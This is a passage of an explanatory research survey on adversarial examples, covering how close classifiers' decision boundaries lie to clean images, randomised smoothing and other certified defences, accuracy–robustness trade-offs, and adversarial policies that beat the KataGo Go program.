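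Suppose that the boundary near a clean image is flat and lies at a distance $d$. Whether a noisy copy crosses it depends only on how far the noise moves the image towards the boundary. Normal noise has the same spread in every direction, so this movement is a normal value with standard deviation σ. The share of copies that cross is therefore

$$\mu = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

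If a model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, its boundary is 0.23 from the clean image. The copies themselves are much farther away, because noise of 0.1 in each of $n$ values adds up to a distance of about $0.1\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, that distance is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by about 1 of its 255 steps, while the noise typically moves it by about 25.

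As on the spheres, a much lower error rate moves the boundary only slightly farther from the clean image. Even at one error in a billion copies, the distance would be only 0.60.

Even if the boundary is not flat, the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution limits how far most noisy copies can be from an error. If a model's error rate on the copies is $\mu$, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This is the same argument as for the spheres, and it applies to any photograph because the added noise is normally distributed.

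But the theorem doesn't cover the clean image at the centre of the noise. A model could be wrong only on inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image. At σ = 0.1, it would get 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and a typical copy would be about 0.17 from an error, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one. Only experiments can show whether trained networks behave like this model or like the one with a flat boundary.

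### How closely trained networks follow the formula

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the error nearest to the clean image. They tested ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the distances they found were close to those given by the formula. The networks' adversarial examples are therefore about as close as those of a linear model with the same error rate in noise.

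Single images can fit the flat-boundary estimate less well. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.25. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.19, but an attack that could use any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. A flat boundary at 0.024 would make the network mislabel about 38% of the noisy copies.

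The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula. Its errors were farther from the clean images than its error rate in noise predicted, and the gap may be larger than measured because the search stopped at a distance of 1. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the relationship did not hold at all. That network seems to withstand small changes by turning grey pixels black or white, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly in noise of σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network classified 96.9% correctly. A model can therefore become more robust without getting better in noise, and nearly flat boundaries are a common result of training but aren't mathematically necessary.

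The formula also doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people classify correctly. Training on noisy images reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

### Boundaries that are close from the start

A network may have a decision boundary close to its inputs even before training. The simplest case is a linear model with random weights $w$, whose boundary is the plane where $w \cdot x = 0$. For an input $x$ with $n$ values, the distance to this plane has the same distribution as a random point's height above or below the equator on a sphere of radius $\|x\|$, so it is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$. For an input with 3,072 values, this is 1.8% of the input's length.

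*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that the same scaling holds for most random ReLU networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before, and that gradient descent with small steps finds the errors. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step is enough for networks with a single hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks with a wide range of widths, and explains the effect by showing that these networks compute functions that are very close to linear.

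Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, gave a simpler proof that also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the input. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, but for rotations instead of data:

1. If the first layer's weights are random and favour no direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights.
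2. In the simplest case, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The network then gives a positive output for half of all the rotated versions of an input and a negative output for the other half.
3. By the isoperimetric inequality, most rotated versions are close to one with the opposite output.
4. A random network treats the original input like any other rotated version, so the original is very probably close to an opposite output too.

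The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For a network that takes 3,072 values as a single list, there is a 95% probability that some change of about 20% of the input's norm will succeed, but that is ten times the linear estimate. For convolutional networks, the guarantee requires a large number of values at each position, and a colour image has only three.

These results offer an alternative to the geometric argument about data. They don't assume that the network makes errors or that the images lie anywhere in particular, so they would apply even to a network that was perfect on its data distribution. But a random network's predictions are no better than chance, and training changes its weights. Robust networks also start from random weights, so the random start can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter in directions where the training data have no component, because the weights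 can keep their initial values there, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed with circles.

Gradient training can also bring the boundary close by itself. Suppose that 100 training examples have the same length and are mutually perpendicular, and let $u$ be the direction of the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's. A linear model that scores each input by its component along $u$ classifies all 100 examples correctly, but moving any example a tenth of its length along $u$, toward the other class, reaches the boundary. A ReLU network can withstand every change shorter than half an example's length if each example has its own hidden unit, which stays off until the input's component along that example reaches half the example's length.

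*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training can nevertheless lead to a network more like the linear model. In the one-hidden-layer networks it studies, the weights of every hidden unit end up as a weighted sum of training examples. Moving an input along a direction like $u$ then pushes all the units towards the wrong answer at once. The proof requires examples that are nearly at right angles to one another and few compared with the number of dimensions. Photographs are too similar to one another to meet the first condition, and the 50 million training points on the 500-dimensional spheres are far too many to meet the second.

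Salvatore and colleagues study the regions of images that a trained network assigns to each class, rather than the path that training takes. They collected images that a network confidently assigned to one class and measured how many directions those images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best had about 250.

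The correlation is clear, but it partly results from how the images were found. Salvatore and colleagues started each image from random pixel values and changed them until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, small changes are enough, so the resulting images vary almost as much as the random starting points. A region with many dimensions also doesn't necessarily make a classifier vulnerable. For example, the rule that labels every point of length above 1.15 "outer" is as robust as any classifier of the spheres can be, even though the region it labels "outer" extends in all 500 dimensions.

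### Predictive features that people don't use

Networks may also be vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call such patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them.

Ilyas et al. (2019) gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random target label and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network would output that label. They then trained a new network on the changed images with the target labels. To a person, nearly all of these labels were wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a ship. But the new network classified about 63% of unchanged test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in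 real images of the target classes.

On the spheres, a point's length computed from only some of its coordinates is a feature of this kind, because an attacker can change it without changing the point's class. Training only for accuracy does not favor the full length over this partial one.

This explanation identifies the errors, which the geometric argument leaves unspecified. Random noise would also easily cover up faint patterns, which would explain why networks fail on noisy copies that people recognise. The explanation leaves open how many such useful patterns photographs contain and why some networks use them less. Salvatore and colleagues accept the evidence but object that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because their regions as a whole have fewer dimensions.

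### Too little data, computing power or size

A robust classifier may exist but need more data to find. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). For example, suppose each input has 10,000 values, and each value is +1 or −1, depending on its position and the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner that uses one labelled example as its weights classifies more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

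But those weights are mostly noise. For a random input, the errors in the weights largely cancel. An attacker can make them all count in the same direction, so changing each input value by 0.25 is enough to fool the classifier on half of all inputs. If the weights were the true averages, the attacker would need a change of about 1, and weights averaged from 100 examples would require almost as large a change.

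In general, the extra data needed for robustness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. An unlimited supply of data fixed a similar problem in the quadratic network trained on the spheres. The ReLU network still made errors after training on 50 million points, so a lack of data wasn't its only problem.

Finding a robust classifier can also take too much computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it. A simple linear rule is accurate on these tasks and easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm of a very broad kind can find a robust rule. They designed the tasks to have this property, and nobody has shown that photographs have the same structure.

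Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a "law of robustness", under which a model needs roughly $n \times d$ parameters (adjustable numbers) to fit $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions with a smooth function. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extended this to classifiers in *The Price of Robustness*. Because a classifier's output jumps from one label to another, they replaced smoothness with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. A model that fits its training labels better than any available classifier could predict new ones needs on the order of $n \times d$ parameters for this average distance to be large.

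CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the theorem requires about 154 million parameters, more than many image networks have. But the theorem assumes that sets grow quickly in the data distribution, as they do on the sphere, and CIFAR-10 contains sets that hardly grow at all. von Berg and colleagues note that if the data lie on a manifold, $d$ can be the dimension of the manifold instead of the number of values per image. With 24 dimensions, the requirement falls to about 1.2 million parameters. The smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had 6 million, so a lack of parameters probably doesn't explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable. However, von Berg and colleagues found in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that wider networks had more distant boundaries.

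The limits on data and computation explain why a model makes errors, so they are compatible with the geometric argument. The limit on model size depends on the same assumption about the data as the geometric argument, and is just as uncertain for photographs.

### Does better accuracy bring robustness?

Better accuracy alone doesn't make image classifiers robust. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The most robust network in a 2026 survey is slightly less accurate, at 93.60%, but still classifies 75.28% of images correctly under the same attacks. If the error rate determined how close errors are to typical images, the two networks would be about equally vulnerable.

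Some researchers think that classifiers have to give up some accuracy to become robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed an example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In a version of it with specific numbers, each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. Their average predicts the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who changes each feature by at most 0.06 can make the weak features look like those of the other class, but can't reverse the strong feature.

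A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. The attacker can create that conflict whenever the strong feature is right.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a conflict for linear classifiers, but the reasoning applies to any classifier. It depends on an attack that can make one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between classes suggest that attacks of the usual sizes can rarely do this to photographs.

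Morris and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be mild when a classifier's boundary can take any shape. They compared the best classifier against attacks of size ε with the most accurate classifier. The distance between their boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. But these bounds describe ideal classifiers, and learning one from examples is much harder. For attacks of size 0.1 in 24 dimensions, their proof for finite data requires on the order of $10^{36}$ examples or more.

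In practice, robust networks are still less accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the main public ranking with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and largest change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
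|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four models date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer in the ranking in July 2026. The CIFAR-10 figure of 75.28% is higher than the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks that network first.

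The differences in the last column are larger than the accuracy lost to robustness alone, because the best ordinary models also have different designs. Bunzel could compare some robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (for robustness to ℓ∞ attacks), 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

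This trade-off isn't fixed, because accuracy and robustness have improved together. The CIFAR-10 model in the table's first row is more accurate than the older model by Madry and colleagues, by about 6 percentage points without an attack and 28 under attack. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data, which fits the explanations based on a shortage of data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, most of them made by an image generator.

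Scaling up current methods will probably not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, however large the network and its training set. That is close to their estimate for people, but matching people with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

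The estimate for people comes from only three members of the research team, who looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues used these three people's answers and those of OpenAI's GPT-4 model to judge that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. The other 1,902 were still recognisable, so most of the network's failures under attack were real mistakes.

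## What does the result mean for testing and defending models?

Zero errors on a random test puts an upper bound on how often a model is likely to fail when nobody is trying to make it fail. If somebody might try, testing should also include a directed search for errors and, where possible, a proof that there are none near the tested inputs. Gilmer and colleagues advised defending models by lowering their error rate. This is largely right for errors on the spheres, but for images it is only one of several ways to gain robustness.

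### Random tests, attacks and proofs

Gilmer and colleagues gave two estimates of the error rate for a quadratic network trained on a million points, $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-20}$. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of $10^{-11}$ requires about $3 \times 10^{11}$ test points without a mistake. A computer that tests a million points per second would need three and a half days to do this, and more than nine million years to rule out a rate of $10^{-20}$. The manifold attack takes at most 1,000 steps from each starting point, so it can find an error in seconds.

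The random test is still useful. If nobody tampers with the inputs and they keep coming from the same distribution, an error rate of $10^{-11}$ hardly matters.

A failed attack is harder to interpret because the result depends on how good the attack was. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failure usually shows only that one attack found nothing, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. On the spheres, researchers can test the attack itself by running it on a quadratic network, whose nearest errors they can calculate from the coefficients.

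A proof that a model makes no errors doesn't depend on anyone's skill at searching for them. For the quadratic network, checking that all 500 coefficients are in the correct range proves that there are no errors anywhere on the spheres. For other networks, a proof usually covers only changes up to a certain size to one input. Exact methods determine whether any such change alters the model's answer, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 hidden values. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input. Both kinds of method usually prove only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right.

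On the spheres, a few proofs could replace a very large random test. Suppose a method can prove that the inner sphere contains no errors within 0.3 of a given point on it. If five independently drawn inner points all pass, one can be 95% confident that more than half of all inner points would pass, since otherwise the chance of five passes would be at most 1 in 32. By the inequality of Aubrun and colleagues, the error rate on the inner sphere is then below one in 10 billion. A random test would need about 30 billion points to establish this.

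Five failed attacks wouldn't justify the same conclusion, because each might have missed a nearby error. The shortcut also doesn't work for photographs. CIFAR-10 contains sets of about 5% of the images that are far from most of the others, so a model could be provably safe around most images and still be wrong on about 5% of the dataset.

### Is a lower error rate the only defence?

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, for the spheres, only a lower error rate can make a model substantially more robust. This holds only if every set of errors grows quickly when expanded to include nearby points, and the model's errors are already about as far from typical inputs as its error rate allows. The conclusion also covers only errors on the spheres. If an attacker can move points off the spheres, a rule that classifies points by their length becomes far more robust when its threshold moves from 1.001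 to 1.15, although its error rate is zero at both thresholds.

Images don't meet these conditions, and on MNIST, adversarial training moved the errors farther away without making them rarer. Gilmer and colleagues also noted that even if a similar theorem held for images, defence would still be possible but would require better accuracy.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a more general account of the two ways to improve. Under attack, a classifier's excess risk (how much worse it does than the best possible classifier) is comparable to its ordinary excess risk plus a separate term called boundary susceptibility, so a defender can work on either one. But reducing boundary susceptibility can lower ordinary accuracy. For some kinds of attack, the methods that learn ordinary accuracy fastest are also not the best at learning robustness.

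### Can a detector recognise adversarial examples?

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect tampered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues argued that this can't work on the spheres. Most errors there, including those that occur by chance, are close to correctly classified points, so a detector can't use that closeness to identify an attack.

Misclassified points can have something in common that a detector could use. In the quadratic network with coefficients of 0.4 and 1.2, an ordinary point has about half its squared length in each group of axes, while every misclassified point has less than 25% or more than 76% of its squared length in the first group. A detector that flagged anything outside the range from 30% to 70% would catch every error and almost never flag an ordinary point. But anyone who knew this much about the errors could correct the network instead.

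The theorem implies that, on the spheres, a detector helps only as much as an equal reduction in the model's error rate would. This is because the isoperimetric inequality applies to any set of points, including the errors that the detector misses. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere and a detector catches 99% of those errors. The undetected errors then cover one point in 10,000, and the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest undetected error is at most about 0.17, compared with a limit of about 0.10 for the model alone.

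Inputs off the spheres are easy to detect because their length is neither 1.0 nor 1.3. The nearest errors to an image also seem to lie mostly off the data manifold, so tampered images may well share a feature that a detector could use. But nobody has an equivalent test for photographs, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for an input that fools both it and the model. Gilmer and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods.

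### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns a model that is accurate in noise into one with guaranteed robustness. Cohen and colleagues did not invent it, but they proved the best possible guarantee for it. The method works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Have the original model classify all the copies.
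3. Output the most common label.
4. Use the votes to calculate a lower confidence limit, $p$, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.

If $p$ is more than one half, no change to the input with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed model's output.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance $t$. Among models that give the winning label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, that share falls the most in a model with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. There it falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - t/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $t$ is less than $R$.

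For an ordinary network, the same formula gives only Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error. The smoothed model has a guarantee because a small patch of errors can't change the majority vote. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the guarantee depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the change, so it holds for any model. *RRISE* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers every change within the radius, however the attacker found it.

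For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "cat". At 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.9%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.29$, or about 0.57.

The limits of random testing return here. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the votes can't rule out a small share of errors. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, and 6σ about 7 billion. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Their results were:

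| Certified ℓ2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, moves each colour value by about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

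The original model also has to be accurate on noisy inputs, and a model that is accurate on clean inputs may not be. On the 500-dimensional spheres, adding noise with a σ of 0.1 to an inner point increases its length from 1 to about 2.4. The 1.15 rule, which is perfect on clean data, would label practically every noisy copy "outer", so the smoothed version would label the original point "outer" too. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their models on noisy images.

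For smoothed models, then, a version of the advice to reduce errors applies to photographs. Making fewer errors on noisy copies of an image increases the guaranteed distance.

### Voting within small cells

Głuch and Urbanke asked whether accuracy on ordinary data could be enough. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, they construct a task in which smoothing raises an exponentially small error rate to at least 25%. Their alternative replaces noisy copies with real data:

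1. Divide the input space at random into cells, each too small to contain points from both classes. On the spheres, this means less than 0.3 across.
2. Find the cell that contains the new input.
3. Have the original model classify data points from the same cell, and output the majority label.

Every point in a cell gets the model's majority label for that cell, so an attacker has to move the input across a cell boundary to change its label. The majority label can be wrong only if the model misclassifies at least half of the data in the cell, so the new error rate is at most twice the old one. To form the cells, Głuch and Urbanke draw balls of one random size around a set of centres, taken in random order. Each cell is the part of a ball that earlier balls don't cover. Any given input is then unlikely to be very close to a boundary.

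The method gives a proof, but the guaranteed distance is tiny. Suppose the original model has a 1% error rate on the spheres and the defender accepts a 10% success rate for attacks. With the constants in the proof, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.000002. The sphere theorem would allow a model with the same error rate to keep 90% of points up to about 0.047 from the nearest error, which is more than 20,000 times the guaranteed distance.

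Głuch and Urbanke argue that their method is nearly optimal on the spheres, unless the original model's error rate is far below the accepted attack success rate. That argument relies on their overestimate of how fast a cap grows. With the correct growth, the theoretical limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, while their guarantee shrinks as $1/n$. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unsatisfactory for a model as accurate as the ReLU network with no observed errors.

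The method is also impractical to run in high dimensions. Covering the inner sphere in 500 dimensions takes more than $10^{400}$ cells of this size, so no dataset would have another point in the right cell. On the spheres, one could generate new points inside the cell, because the distribution is known. For photographs, one would have to use arbitrary points in the cell and hope that the model treats them like real images.

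### Correcting and learning classifiers in 2026

*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali et al., 2026) considers a bank that buys a loan-approval model. The seller may have hidden a backdoor that lets a slight change to an application get it approved. The bank can run the model on any input and has a sample of real data. An algorithm must either reject the model or return a corrected version that rarely disagrees with the original and has few inputs near its decision boundary. If the original is as robust as the seller claims, the algorithm must accept it.

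*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) reports that the method works for any data distribution, but that the corrected model's guaranteed radius is smaller than the one the seller claimed. In $n$ dimensions it is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 22 in 500 dimensions and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This loss is unavoidable in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

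Lange and colleagues study how to learn a robust classifier from labelled examples when the inputs are normally distributed. They consider the class of all classifiers for which the probability of an input lying within $r$ of the decision boundary is at most $Kr$, for every $r$. For half-spaces and balls, $K$ doesn't grow with the dimension. Their algorithm finds a classifier that is almost as accurate as the best classifier in this class and has at most a constant times as many inputs near its boundary.

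It does this by fitting a polynomial with one extra input for distance to the boundary. The polynomial is constrained to change at least as fast along the extra input as along the real ones. Its values at $+r$ and $-r$ on the extra input then give approximate upper and lower limits on what an attacker can achieve by moving the real input a distance $r$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed using an extra input this way.

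If the accuracy may fall short of the best by ε, and $Kr$ is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly $n^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. This nearly matches a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms designed only for accuracy, so requiring robustness adds little to the computation needed to learn from normally distributed data. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues had shown that it can add a great deal on specially constructed tasks. But the algorithm is efficient only in theory, since with $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in 500 dimensions, the formula gives about $10^{270}$ steps.

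*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relies on the structure of real image data, as the localisation results of Pal and colleagues suggest one should. An existing network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the lists for each class roughly follow a normal distribution. The classifier picks the class whose distribution fits best and calculates a certified radius from how much better it fits than the second-best. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or beats that of earlier methods.

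### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A system can be far better than any human on average and still lose to an opponent that searches for its mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

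The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When Wang and colleagues blocked this attack, further training produced a different one. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet this adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

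KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tried their own repair, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The first three rows of the table are earlier results by Wang and colleagues. The last column shows how many positions KataGo examined before each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

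| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 97% | 4,096 |
| 2022, no repair | 72% | 10 million |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, against a new kind of attack | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
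| After nine rounds, final adversary from the training | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |

The repairs helped, since most of the later adversaries won less often or only when KataGo searched less. Each repaired version learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not a new one. The separately trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used for the version it beat. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones, with variations that people find minor. The ring attack also beat a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built with a different type of network, a vision transformer.

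These games illustrate the gap between average and worst-case performance, but they don't test the geometric explanation. The adversary steers the game over many moves into positions that rarely occur in normal play, rather than making a small change to a typical position, and nobody has measured how close KataGo's mistakes are to ordinary positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training, because KataGo plays against itself and so rarely meets an opponent that would exploit it.
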